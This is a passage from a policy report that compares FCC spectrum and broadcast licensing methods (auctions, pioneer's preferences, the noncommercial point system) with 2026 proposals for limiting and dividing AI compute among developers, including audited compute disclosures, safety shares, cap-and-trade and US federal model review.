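His third concern was litigation. Losers could still challenge the winner's qualifications, and companies that had bid too much would ask for more time to pay or to build. The C block and the DISH case proved him right about both. The FCC replied in 1998 that Congress had allowed it to settle such challenges by a procedure faster than a hearing. That seems correct for most licenses, since the DISH dispute lasted eight years but kept only 197 of 1,611 licenses out of use.

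Blake's broadest worry was that selling licenses would influence the earlier decision about how to use the frequencies. He doubted that public television, which had received a third of the channels in the 1950s and 1960s, would do as well once every channel had a price. Hazlett and colleagues strongly favor auctions but also warn that they may worsen the artificial scarcity that regulators create. A government can earn more per unit by keeping the supply small, and it would have the same incentive if it sold compute under a cap it set itself.

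### The lapse and return of auction authority

By early 2024 the FCC had held more than 100 auctions. Umair Javed of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, told the Technology Policy Institute panel that they had raised more than $200 billion. The largest, for frequencies in the C-band, brought in $81 billion. The 2022 auction, the last before the panel met, offered more than 8,000 licenses and took about a month.

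The FCC could not hold another auction because Congress had let the agency's general auction authority expire in March 2023. The agency therefore still held the 197 licenses from the DISH case after the litigation ended. In December 2024 Congress authorized an auction of only the unsold AWS-3 frequencies and told the FCC to begin it by June 23, 2026. The proceeds were to repay up to $3.08 billion that the FCC could borrow to help small telephone companies replace Chinese equipment, and another $220 million for regional technology programs.

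In February 2025 the FCC proposed rules for that auction and asked whether to offer credits to small and rural companies and whether to let Native American tribes obtain licenses before the bidding. According to the Congressional Research Service, some objected that these preferences could delay the auction or reduce the proceeds Congress was counting on. Their argument supports Blake's suspicion that revenue would shape the rules, regardless of what the statute said about the public interest.

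In July 2025, Congress restored the FCC's general authority to auction spectrum and told it to auction at least 300 megahertz, including at least 100 megahertz from the upper C-band within two years. The FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2025), a November proposal, would make up to 180 megahertz available there. Satellites use most of these frequencies to deliver programs to radio and television stations, and aircraft use the neighboring band for altimeters, which measure their height above the ground. Before the FCC can sell the licenses, it has to decide how to move the satellite services, who will pay for the move, and how much space to leave between the frequencies used by mobile phones and those used by altimeters.

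## Pioneer's preferences and the noncommercial point system

The FCC kept trying to award some licenses on merit after auctions began. In 1991 it had started promising licenses to companies that developed new wireless technology, and Congress ended that program in 1997. The FCC still compares rival applicants for noncommercial stations, such as those run by colleges, churches and public radio groups. Since 2000 it has done this by adding up each applicant's points.

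### A license for inventors

Under hearings or lotteries, a company could spend years developing a new service, persuade the FCC to set aside frequencies for it, and then lose the license to a rival that had not helped develop it. The FCC created the pioneer's preference to reduce that risk. A company that earned one would receive a license without facing competing applications, if it met the ordinary qualifications.

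The FCC's *Establishment of New Personal Communications Services* (1994) sets out what a company had to show:

- It had developed the new service or technology, or brought it to a "more advanced or effective state".
- The technology was feasible, or at least had preliminary experimental results behind it.
- The rules that the FCC adopted for the service were a reasonable outgrowth of the company's proposal.

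The FCC judged each company against a standard, rather than against the other applicants as in a comparative hearing, so several companies could win, or none. It still had to decide how much each company had contributed.

The program's largest contest was for broadband PCS, the successor to cellular service. The FCC tentatively chose three winners in October 1992. In December 1993, it confirmed them and rejected 47 other requests.

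| Winner | What the FCC rewarded | License area |
|---|---|---|
| American Personal Communications (APC) | Methods for sharing frequencies with existing microwave links | Washington and Baltimore |
| Cox Enterprises | Equipment connecting wireless handsets to cable television networks | Los Angeles and San Diego |
| Omnipoint | The first practical PCS equipment for the 2 GHz band | New York and northern New Jersey |

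These achievements were hard to compare. Omnipoint had built working equipment, which other companies used in their own experiments. APC had developed a system for predicting and avoiding interference, and also earned credit for changing the policy debate, which had centered on moving the microwave links before PCS could begin. APC's tests found enough unused spectrum for PCS to start at once.

The FCC denied pioneer's preferences to AT&T, Bell Atlantic and the chip designer Qualcomm, among others. It found that some requests did not fit the rules it had adopted, some did not demonstrate innovation or feasibility, and some did not identify a specific technology that the applicant had advanced.

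### Making the pioneers pay

Rivals also objected to the size of the awards. Each winner received 30 megahertz of spectrum across a large region. The cable company Cablevision called this a windfall and proposed 20 megahertz in a smaller area. Fidelity Investments and its partner Cylink thought 10 megahertz would be enough. The FCC sided with the winners, who had designed and tested their systems in the frequencies they requested.

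The pioneers' three licenses covered some of the country's largest cities, and the other 99 licenses in the same two blocks sold at auction for an average of about $71 million each. By the time the FCC confirmed the pioneers' awards, Congress had authorized auctions, so their competitors would have to pay for similar licenses. The pioneers were originally exempt from paying, but pressure from government and industry ended the exemption, according to RCR Wireless' *Pondering the Fate of Pioneer's Program*.

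Congress set what pioneers would pay in the 1994 law that implemented the GATT trade agreement. The FCC had to find the average winning bid per resident for comparable licenses, subtract 15 percent, and multiply the result by the population of the pioneer's area. If comparable licenses sold for $20 per resident, a pioneer serving 10 million people would pay $170 million instead of $200 million. The pioneer also kept the assurance that nobody could outbid it, which may have been worth more than the discount.

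The FCC required winners to build systems that substantially used the technology it had rewarded, and to keep their licenses for three years or until they met a construction requirement, whichever came first. RCR Wireless' *Omnipoint-Qualcomm Pioneer's Preference Battle Builds* describes how Qualcomm later invoked these obligations to try to stop Omnipoint from transferring its New York license to VoiceStream as part of a $1.7 billion merger. Qualcomm said Omnipoint had not met the obligations, but Qualcomm had a stake in the dispute because it wanted the license for itself. The FCC had created the problem by tying a license to one design in an industry where designs changed quickly.

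The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 ended the program, and the FCC dismissed all the pending requests. In April 1998 the FCC refused to reconsider Qualcomm's request because it no longer had the power to grant preferences. Qualcomm eventually became the only company to win a preference through the courts, according to InternetNews' *FCC Grants QUALCOMM Pioneer Preference*. The article reports nearly 140 parties and more than 1,500 applications over the program's six years, but only five grants.

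Auctions had weakened the case for pioneer's preferences. An inventor could now buy a license instead of having to persuade a judge or win a lottery, and every preference reduced what the Treasury received. But a small company with a good invention and little money could still lose at auction, and the 15 percent discount did not help it much because it still had to raise the other 85 percent.

### Why noncommercial stations got points

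The FCC reserves about 20 percent of broadcast channels for noncommercial educational stations. When Congress extended auctions to broadcasting in 1997, it exempted these stations but let the FCC use lotteries for them.

Hearings for noncommercial applicants had already broken down. The FCC had conceded in 1992 that its "vague standard" might make a rational choice between applicants "difficult, if not impossible". *FCC seeks a better way to choose noncommercial spectrum licensees* (Conciatore, 1998) reports that after the FCC stopped holding the hearings, rivals had to negotiate among themselves. One might buy out the other, or they might agree to share the frequency. Public broadcasters complained that some applicants filed only to be paid to withdraw.

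In October 1998 the FCC proposed either a lottery or a point system. National Public Radio (NPR) and the association of public television stations had earlier favored some form of hearing with new criteria, including applicants' plans for community service. Todd Gray, a lawyer who represented about 300 public stations, doubted that points could measure merit. Two applicants might both be part of a community's cultural life, he said, and the question was "which is more integrated?" Doug Vernier, who managed a public radio station in Iowa, thought either method would be better than the deadlock.

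By August 1999 the FCC had 1,102 conflicting applications for noncommercial FM stations, in 371 groups. A lottery would have resolved them quickly but left the results to chance. The agency also worried that the preference the law gave applicants with few other media interests would hurt statewide educational networks.

In April 2000, the FCC adopted a point system for choosing among noncommercial educational applicants. It expected to decide faster by calculating scores instead of writing detailed hearing opinions (*Reexamination of Comparative Standards for Noncommercial Educational Applicants*, 2000). The FCC's earlier integration formula had also used numbers, but it scored owners' promises to work at the station. The new system gave the most points to applicants that had already been local for two years.

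### How the system works

The FCC accepts applications only during announced filing windows. Applicants whose proposals conflict can first try to settle or change their engineering plans. If the proposals still conflict and would serve different communities, the FCC asks whether one would do much more for people who receive little noncommercial radio.

A Native American tribe proposing the first tribal-owned noncommercial station in a community on its land wins outright. Otherwise, an applicant qualifies for a preference if it would bring a first or second noncommercial radio service to at least 10 percent of the population it would reach, and to at least 2,000 people. When several applicants qualify, one wins at this stage only if it would serve at least 5,000 more such people than the next best applicant. The FCC first compares how many people would get a first service, then adds those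 who would get a second.

Applicants who remain go on to the point system. The FCC (2026) restated the criteria in June, with a maximum of seven points.

| Criterion | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Established local applicant | 3 | For at least two years, a headquarters, a campus or the homes of 75 percent of board members within 25 miles of the community |
| Diversity of ownership | 2 | No interest in another station whose main coverage area overlaps |
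| Statewide network | 2 | Programs for a large network of schools or campuses; only for applicants without diversity points |
| Technical proposal | 1 or 2 | At least 10 percent (1 point) or 25 percent (2 points) more area and population than the next best proposals |

For a full-power FM station, the FCC breaks a tie by going down this list until one applicant is ahead:

1. The applicant with the fewest existing radio stations and construction permits wins.
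2. The applicant with the fewest pending applications wins.
3. An applicant wins if it lost on points or a tie-breaker in an earlier window, has existed continuously since then, and still has no noncommercial station.
4. The tied applicants share the channel, and if they cannot agree on hours within 90 days, the FCC gives them equal time.

A winner must keep the local and ownership qualifications that earned it points until the station has been on the air for four years. An applicant that won by serving an underserved area cannot reduce that service during the same period. The 2000 rules also let a winner sell the station during those years only to a buyer that would have earned as many points, and for no more than the winner's reasonable expenses. This removed the quick resale profit that had attracted speculators to the cellular lotteries.

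### Three applicants in northern California

The FCC's *Comparative Consideration of 27 Groups of Mutually Exclusive Applications* (2022) includes a contest among three applicants proposing stations in Meridian, Richfield and Willows. Adventist Compassion Care, the Richfield applicant, did not claim that it would serve an underserved area, so the FCC eliminated it before counting any points. The contest between the other two applicants was close.

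| | Vida Vale Vivir (Meridian) | Stonewall Alliance of Chico (Willows) |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving a first noncommercial service | 11,768 | 12,306 |
| People receiving a first or second service | 21,133 | 21,772 |
| Area covered | 3,796 sq km | 4,791 sq km |
| Total population covered | 31,271 | 33,049 |
| Points for being local | 0 | 3 |
| Points for diversity of ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Technical points | 0 | 0 |
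| **Total** | **2** | **5** |

Neither applicant led by 5,000 people on either measure of underserved listeners, so the FCC compared them on points. Stonewall's signal would cover 26 percent more area but only 6 percent more people. It earned no technical points because those required a lead of at least 10 percent on both. Stonewall won on the three points it earned for being local. Without them, the two would have tied, and the FCC would have counted how many stations each already had.

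Being local decided two of the first five groups in the order, and having fewer existing stations decided the other three. No applicant in those groups earned a technical point. In a Florida contest, one applicant's signal would have reached 23 percent more people than its rival's, but it earned no technical point because its coverage area was only 7 percent larger. That applicant still won because it had one station and its rival had two.

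### American Family Association v. FCC

The main court test of the point system was *American Family Association, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Sentelle, 2004). The association, a Christian ministry with 113 noncommercial stations, argued that the system discriminated against national religious networks, which usually owned their stations and so had trouble earning points for diversity or for being local. NPR's member stations could carry national programs and still earn both kinds of points, because NPR did not own them.

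The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FCC. Judge David Sentelle reasoned that the criteria favored decentralized organizations, whether religious or not, and that the association's stations could compete more easily if it gave up control of them. This is a good legal answer to the charge of religious discrimination, but the association was right about the practical effect. Two stations could broadcast equally little local material and receive very different scores.

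The state of Oregon, which also sued, wanted points for producing programs locally and argued that a local headquarters did not guarantee local production. Sentelle replied that the FCC was rewarding local control over the choice of programs, wherever they were made, and that a town might want more educational programs than its residents could produce.

Oregon also doubted that the FCC could catch false claims. The agency planned to audit applications at random and check whether the highest scorer qualified, and it expected rivals to report errors. The court found these checks reasonable, even if Oregon was right that they might not be enough.

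The court deferred to the FCC on one point, its assumption that networks covering several states were worse at providing educational programs than large networks within one state. Sentelle wrote that the judges had "no obvious way of verifying" this. Quoting *Bechtel*, the court warned that the FCC might have to reconsider the system if its predictions proved wrong. By 2026 the point system was nearly as old as the integration credit had been when the same court struck it down, and it still used the four criteria and the point values that the FCC adopted in 2000.

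### What the points leave out

The FCC awards points for facts it can check with an address, a list of board members or a coverage map. None of the points depends on whether the station's programs would be good, its managers are competent or listeners want another station of that kind. A local group with poor plans scores three points more than an excellent broadcaster from 50 miles away. This is partly an advantage, because officials do not have to judge programs. A compute regulator could just as easily give points for a written safety policy, but the points would not show whether the developer followed it.

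Scoring applicants on checkable facts also favors those who complete their paperwork carefully. In the Florida contest, the FCC eliminated DND Ministries, which had certified that it would bring a first noncommercial service to an underserved area but had not stated how many people would receive it. An applicant that mistakenly says it does not qualify for a point cannot correct the error after the deadline. Changes made after the deadline can lower a score but cannot raise it. The FCC adopted this rule to prevent "gamesmanship", such as selling a station after seeing who else had applied.

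The agency has also had to exclude easy ways of appearing local. A post office box, a lawyer's office or a vacation home does not count as a headquarters or residence. Financial backers can count as owners if they supply more than a third of the money and either provide much of the programming or have other media in the market. The FCC had learned from the integration credit what could happen if it ignored financial backers.

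Low-power FM, a separate service for small community stations, has had similar trouble. In September 2026 the FCC dismissed 36 applications from a 2023 filing window for failing the service's localism requirements, according to *FCC Dismisses 36 LPFM Applications for Ties to "Prohibited" LPFM Network* (Langan, 2026). Because these requirements determine who may apply at all, falsely appearing local can matter even more than it does under the point system.

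### Speed and recent changes

The point system is much faster than hearings. The FCC compared 76 groups in a single order in 2007 and another 32, from an October 2007 filing window, in 2010. After the November 2021 window, it identified 231 groups of conflicting applications. It issued the order covering the California and Florida contests less than nine months after the filing deadline, while a routine hearing would have taken far longer to settle even one contest. However, several applications from the 2021 window were still pending in March 2026, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Parts 1, 73, 74 and 76 of the Commission's Rules* (2026).

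Before the 2021 window, the FCC added the tie-breaker for applicants that had previously lost and made it easier to earn diversity points by promising to sell an overlapping station. It limited each applicant to ten applications in that window.

In 2026 the FCC prepared to use its point system in its first filing window for noncommercial translators on the reserved FM channels. A translator is a small station that rebroadcasts another station's signal. The FCC again set a general limit of ten applications, mainly to deter speculation, and required winners to keep rebroadcasting the same station for four years. Four translator applications had been waiting since 2000.

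Even simple criteria needed more explanation. A translator's signal does not have to reach the community named in its application, so an applicant might claim to be local to a town it would not serve. In August, the FCC's *Media Bureau Provides Clarification and Further Guidance on Filing Window* (2026) limited the local points to applicants whose signal would reach at least part of the town. It also corrected the FCC's June instructions for measuring overlap between stations, which had used too weak a signal for existing noncommercial stations. That error made those stations' coverage areas look larger and would have denied some applicants their diversity points.

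The window opened on November 4. RadioInsight's *FCC Extends Non-Commercial FM Translator Filing Window* (2026) reports that the FCC moved the deadline from November 17 to November 23 after a data leak and then a long outage affected the filing system. The outage could affect the results because the last tie-breaker for translators favors whoever filed first. Radio Ink's *Non-Comm FM Translator Hopefuls Enter the Waiting Game* (2026) reports that applicants cannot amend their filings until January 6, while staff work out which ones conflict.

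## How AI compute is awarded now and how a cap might divide it

The US government already awards some computing time on merit, mostly to scientists and in amounts that are small by the standards of commercial AI. It does not limit how much compute an AI company may use. Several people proposed limits in 2026 that would divide compute in different ways.

### Merit awards for researchers

The Department of Energy's INCITE program (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) has awarded time on government supercomputers since 2003. It gives out up to 60 percent of the time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Researchers at universities, companies and government agencies in any country can apply.

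Each proposal goes through two reviews. Panels of outside scientists judge whether the research is important and the plan sound, and laboratory staff check whether the team's software can use such a large machine. Managers of the two computing centers then choose the projects. Applications usually close in June, and winners are announced in November. Researchers regularly ask for more time than the machines can supply, but the managers can give a project part of what it requested. The FCC usually had to give a whole channel to one applicant.

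The National AI Research Resource is meant for researchers and teachers who can't afford the computing power that AI work needs. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private companies, which contribute computing time, models and data. Applicants submit a short proposal, and reviewers consider its merit, the resources it needs and whether the team is ready to use them. The first 35 projects received awards in May 2024. The first call for proposals favored research on safe and trustworthy AI, but reviewers did not compare how carefully applicants built their own AI systems.

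These awards are much smaller than what a leading AI company uses. An award of one million node-hours on Frontier, an Oak Ridge supercomputer made up of roughly 9,400 computers called nodes, would equal about four and a half days of the whole machine. Each node can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, the kind used in AI, so the award would provide at most 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start treating a model as "frontier" at 10²⁶ operations, about 18 times as many.

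A team that loses an INCITE competition may have to postpone a project or use a smaller machine. A company that lost much of its compute could fall behind its rivals for good, so it would have far more reason to lobby or sue.

### Limits based on each company's own compute

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast it advances. A week later the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four options for pacing AI within the United States and suggests starting with the simplest and moving toward the more demanding ones.

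The first option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. For example, a company might have to use all its compute to run finished models for customers, which is called external inference.

The second option would allow some research. Each company would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check the shares but would not have to decide which research counted as safety, because the company would publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. Rivals could copy those results, so the company would have little reason to do secret capability research there.

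The third option restricts which models companies can use to automate AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

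Under the fourth option, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent. Lifland and colleagues think this option would be the best if the government carried it out well, because a company could advance faster by making its work safer. But they concede that risk assessments are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

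The fourth option comes closest to rewarding good safety practices, but it would still hold every company to the same maximum. All of the companies might pass, or none might, so the government would not have to decide which was safest.

The percentages in the second option do not cap the country's total compute either. A company that doubled its supply of chips could double its capability research and still obey the rule. Lifland and colleagues would address this by measuring the models' capabilities and adjusting the percentages if the models advanced too quickly.

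### Checking how companies use their compute

Any of these limits would require someone to check what the companies' chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that even a rule that did not mention compute would need these audited reports, because a company could break it on chips the auditors didn't know about.

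Lifland also wants to slow the research that improves AI software, not just delay large training runs. If researchers kept finding better methods during a delay, they could use them all at once when training resumed, causing a sudden burst of progress. Foreign competitors might also have stolen the methods by then.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such reports might work. A company would record who ran each computing job, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it said did not advance capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

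They give an example of what a company's report might show before and after a limit on capability work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also helps train models | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
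| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit would cover any work that made models more capable, even if it also made them safer. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define this category precisely, and that a company under pressure could exploit the basic version of their method. With extra checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company limited to 15 percent for capability work might be using 21 percent.

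In a blog post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. By this they mean very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research. They call the estimate rough. They do not expect a year to be enough, so they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) also calls for constraints on developers that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A regulator could apply this principle to almost any division of compute, since it concerns how to enforce a limit rather than who gets the larger share.

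Most of these plans would apply the same limit to every company, but Lifland also describes "conditional" limits that take effect only when a company reaches a certain level of risk or capability. One company might then have to slow down while another did not. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a version of this. The plan would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for them. The government would encourage companies that crossed the threshold to move resources into serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer.

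### A fixed share for safety

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer ptd calls for companies to commit at least 25 percent of their compute to safety before their models become much more powerful. The commitment would take effect when models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and the share would rise further as capabilities grew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

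The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd found that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. To choose the 205 points, ptd assumed that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points, which would make it about 147 times as dangerous at 205 as at 169. ptd estimates that the worst AI-related attack so far caused $3 billion to $6 billion in damage, so an attack at 205 points might cause roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl nuclear disaster's cost of about $700 billion.

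Ptd admits this is heavily simplified. Chernobyl can give some idea of how bad an AI disaster might be, but the cost of making a reactor safe is a poor guide to how much compute AI safety research needs. The proposal's advantage is that companies could agree to it before anyone knew which of them would reach 205 points first.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra safety compute should come from. Gan models one company that initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

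If the extra compute comes from customers, capability research continues at the same speed. If it comes from capability research, progress slows by less than the cut, because in the baseline model the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. Cutting the research share from 50 to 40 percent reduces research compute by 20 percent but slows progress by only about 11 percent. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer and makes them wait longer for better models.

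Whether the safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends partly on what happens to the research compute once the company reaches its final level of capability. Customers would stay at 45 percent of all compute if they received none of the freed research compute, and would have 95 percent if they received all of it. In the baseline case, if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent, they would lose a lot from a delay in reaching that level, so taking the safety compute from them at the start does less harm. If they would end up with less, capability research should contribute.

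The answer also depends on how much the company already spends on research. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, cutting research causes relatively little delay, so research would be the better place to take compute from, even if customers could use all the freed compute later.

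In Gan's model, if customers gave up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, and relatively more of the safety work was done early, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk was lower. Gan does not present these figures as forecasts, because they follow from judgments about risk that he built into the scenario. The model may help a regulator decide how large a safety share to require, but it includes only one company, so it can't show how to divide compute among several.

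### Allowances that companies can trade

Governments often limit pollution through cap-and-trade, in which they issue a limited number of allowances to pollute that companies can buy and sell. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar system to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies compete. Each allowance would let a company use a certain amount of power to run AI models for customers. A company could sell the allowances it didn't need or save them for later years, and would pay heavy penalties if it used more power than its allowances covered.

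Companies would receive the allowances free, according to this formula:

Allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computation the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power a fairly efficient company would need per unit of computation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise or lower it for a particular company.

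Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of computation, so each receives 90 allowances. The more efficient company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell ten. The other needs 1 unit, so it must buy ten allowances or reduce its computation to 90 units.

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that, in a simple model, companies would use less computation under this system. More computation improves a company's results, but by less and less, and each unit costs *a* to run. Without trading, the company's best choice is:

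x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

Here *x* is the amount of computation and *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves results. If the company can sell permission to perform a unit of computation at price *b*, then using that unit itself costs *a* + *b*, because it gives up the sale. Its best choice becomes:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company reduces its computation from 10 units to about 7.1. It gains overall if its free allowances cover more than about 8.3 units, since it can sell the allowances it doesn't use.

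The proof is correct but depends on the assumption that allowances have a positive price. A tax of the same size on each unit would reduce computation just as much. In this model the number of free allowances affects only a company's profits, so companies would have a strong incentive to fight over the benchmark and the assistance factors.

The formula also doesn't limit the total number of allowances. A company that performs more computation now receives more allowances later, so it has less reason to cut back. To enforce a firm national cap, the government would have to scale down everyone's allowances whenever the total exceeded the cap.

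Bornstein and Bedi would reduce the assistance factor for companies that used dirty energy, broke the previous year's limit or behaved like monopolists. A government could also raise the factor to reward safety, though Bornstein and Bedi do not suggest this. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 would give each company in the example 108 allowances instead of 90. Bornstein and Bedi leave training uncapped because they fear that limiting it would harm research. Their plan would therefore restrict serving customers, the use that the AI Futures Project wants to expand.

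### Four ways to divide the same total

Suppose companies A, B and C have 600, 300 and 100 units of compute. They use 360, 240 and 40 of those units for capability research, and the government wants to cut that total from 640 to 200. The table shows how many of the 200 units each company might receive under four methods.

| Method | A | B | C | Who proposes this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all: 20% of each company's compute | 120 | 60 | 20 | Lifland and colleagues and Dean and Larsen, with various percentages |
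| Past use: the same cut to each company's earlier research | 112.5 | 75 | 12.5 | Nobody; Bornstein and Bedi describe it but prefer a benchmark |
| Tradable permits: C sells its 20 units to B | 120 | 80 | 0 | Bornstein and Bedi, for customer use only |
| Ranking by safety: the government judges C safest | 100 | 40 | 60 | Nobody |

The commitment ptd wants is also a single rule for all companies, but it sets a minimum for safety instead of a maximum for capability research.

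Dividing compute by past use, which regulators call grandfathering, would favor B because it had devoted 80 percent of its compute to capability research. C, which had been the most restrained, would lose the most. Companies that expected such a rule would have a reason to do more capability research before it began. Setting each company's limit as a percentage of its total compute avoids this problem, but it gives companies a reason to buy more chips.

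A plan for dividing compute would resemble a comparative hearing only if it ranked developers by their safety practices and gave the highest-ranked more. None of the plans that specify how to divide compute would do this, so a safety-conditioned compute license is still a hypothetical policy with no detailed plan.

Even the simpler plans are at an early stage. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects governments to try it anyway as AI advances, and fears they will choose a bad version if nobody has worked out a better one.

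### What US law covers now

As of early December 2026, no US law caps the compute a company may use for training or requires a license to use it. Export rules restrict where companies can send advanced chips, but they don't ration compute among American developers. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must meet its safety disclosure rules. A company can train any number of models above the threshold if it follows those rules.

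ARI would also use this number to identify the few large developers that federal rules should cover. If the other safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to stop a company from developing or using a dangerous system. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider a bill on frontier AI. The House also has a bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so the next Congress may take a different approach.

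The federal government has a process for reviewing new AI models, which President Donald Trump ordered agencies to create on June 2, 2026. In a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) writes that developers can voluntarily give the government and selected "trusted partners" up to 30 days of access before releasing a model to the public. The process covers models with advanced cyberattack and defense abilities, as measured by a classified test, and excludes those whose weights anyone can download. Trump's order bars agencies from treating the process as a mandatory license or approval system. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that it gives the government no authority to block a launch.

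Officials finished the detailed framework in August but showed it only to certain companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that most of the companies that had read the rules were large and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A small company would struggle to prepare for a test if only its larger rivals had seen the rules.

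The process may also be less voluntary than it sounds. In June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic, which then took two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, each of which officials had to approve. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House decided that a model threatened national security.

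Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, therefore calls the arrangement licensing in practice. That seems fair for how the government treated those releases. But the arrangement concerned who could use a finished model. The government did not decide how much compute Anthropic or OpenAI could spend on building the next one.

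In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House safety pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping its system of self-regulation.

### When companies agree to slow down

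Companies that tried to divide or limit compute among themselves could face antitrust claims, because US law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

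The claim relies largely on the events of September 12. Amodei published an essay that day urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported the idea. Amodei recognized the legal risk and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

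The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea does not necessarily prove one. A company can slow down on its own without breaking this part of antitrust law. But a private deal that assigned each company a share of compute would be much easier to challenge in court than four public statements, because its purpose would be to limit what competitors could do.

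The lawsuit is less of a threat to limits the government sets. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress set the limits, each company could obey them without making a deal with its rivals. Congress would probably have to give the companies an explicit antitrust exemption if it let them negotiate their own shares.

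## What the license cases share and where AI compute differs

The weaknesses of the broadcast hearings made one another worse. Because licenses were free and valuable, companies spent heavily to win them. The vague standard let the FCC weigh many factors as it liked. Some of those factors rewarded promises that the agency rarely checked, and the winner could soon sell the station to a buyer who had made no such promises.

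The FCC's other ways of giving out licenses had only some of these weaknesses.

| Method | Price | What decided the winner | Resale | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast hearings | Free | Many factors, including promises, with no fixed weights | After three years, later one | Long, unpredictable cases |
| Cellular lotteries | Free | Chance, if the winner met minimum requirements | Allowed | Nearly 400,000 applications |
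| Pioneer's preferences | Free, later 85% of the average auction price | The FCC's judgment of who had developed new technology | Limited for up to three years | Disputes over who deserved one |
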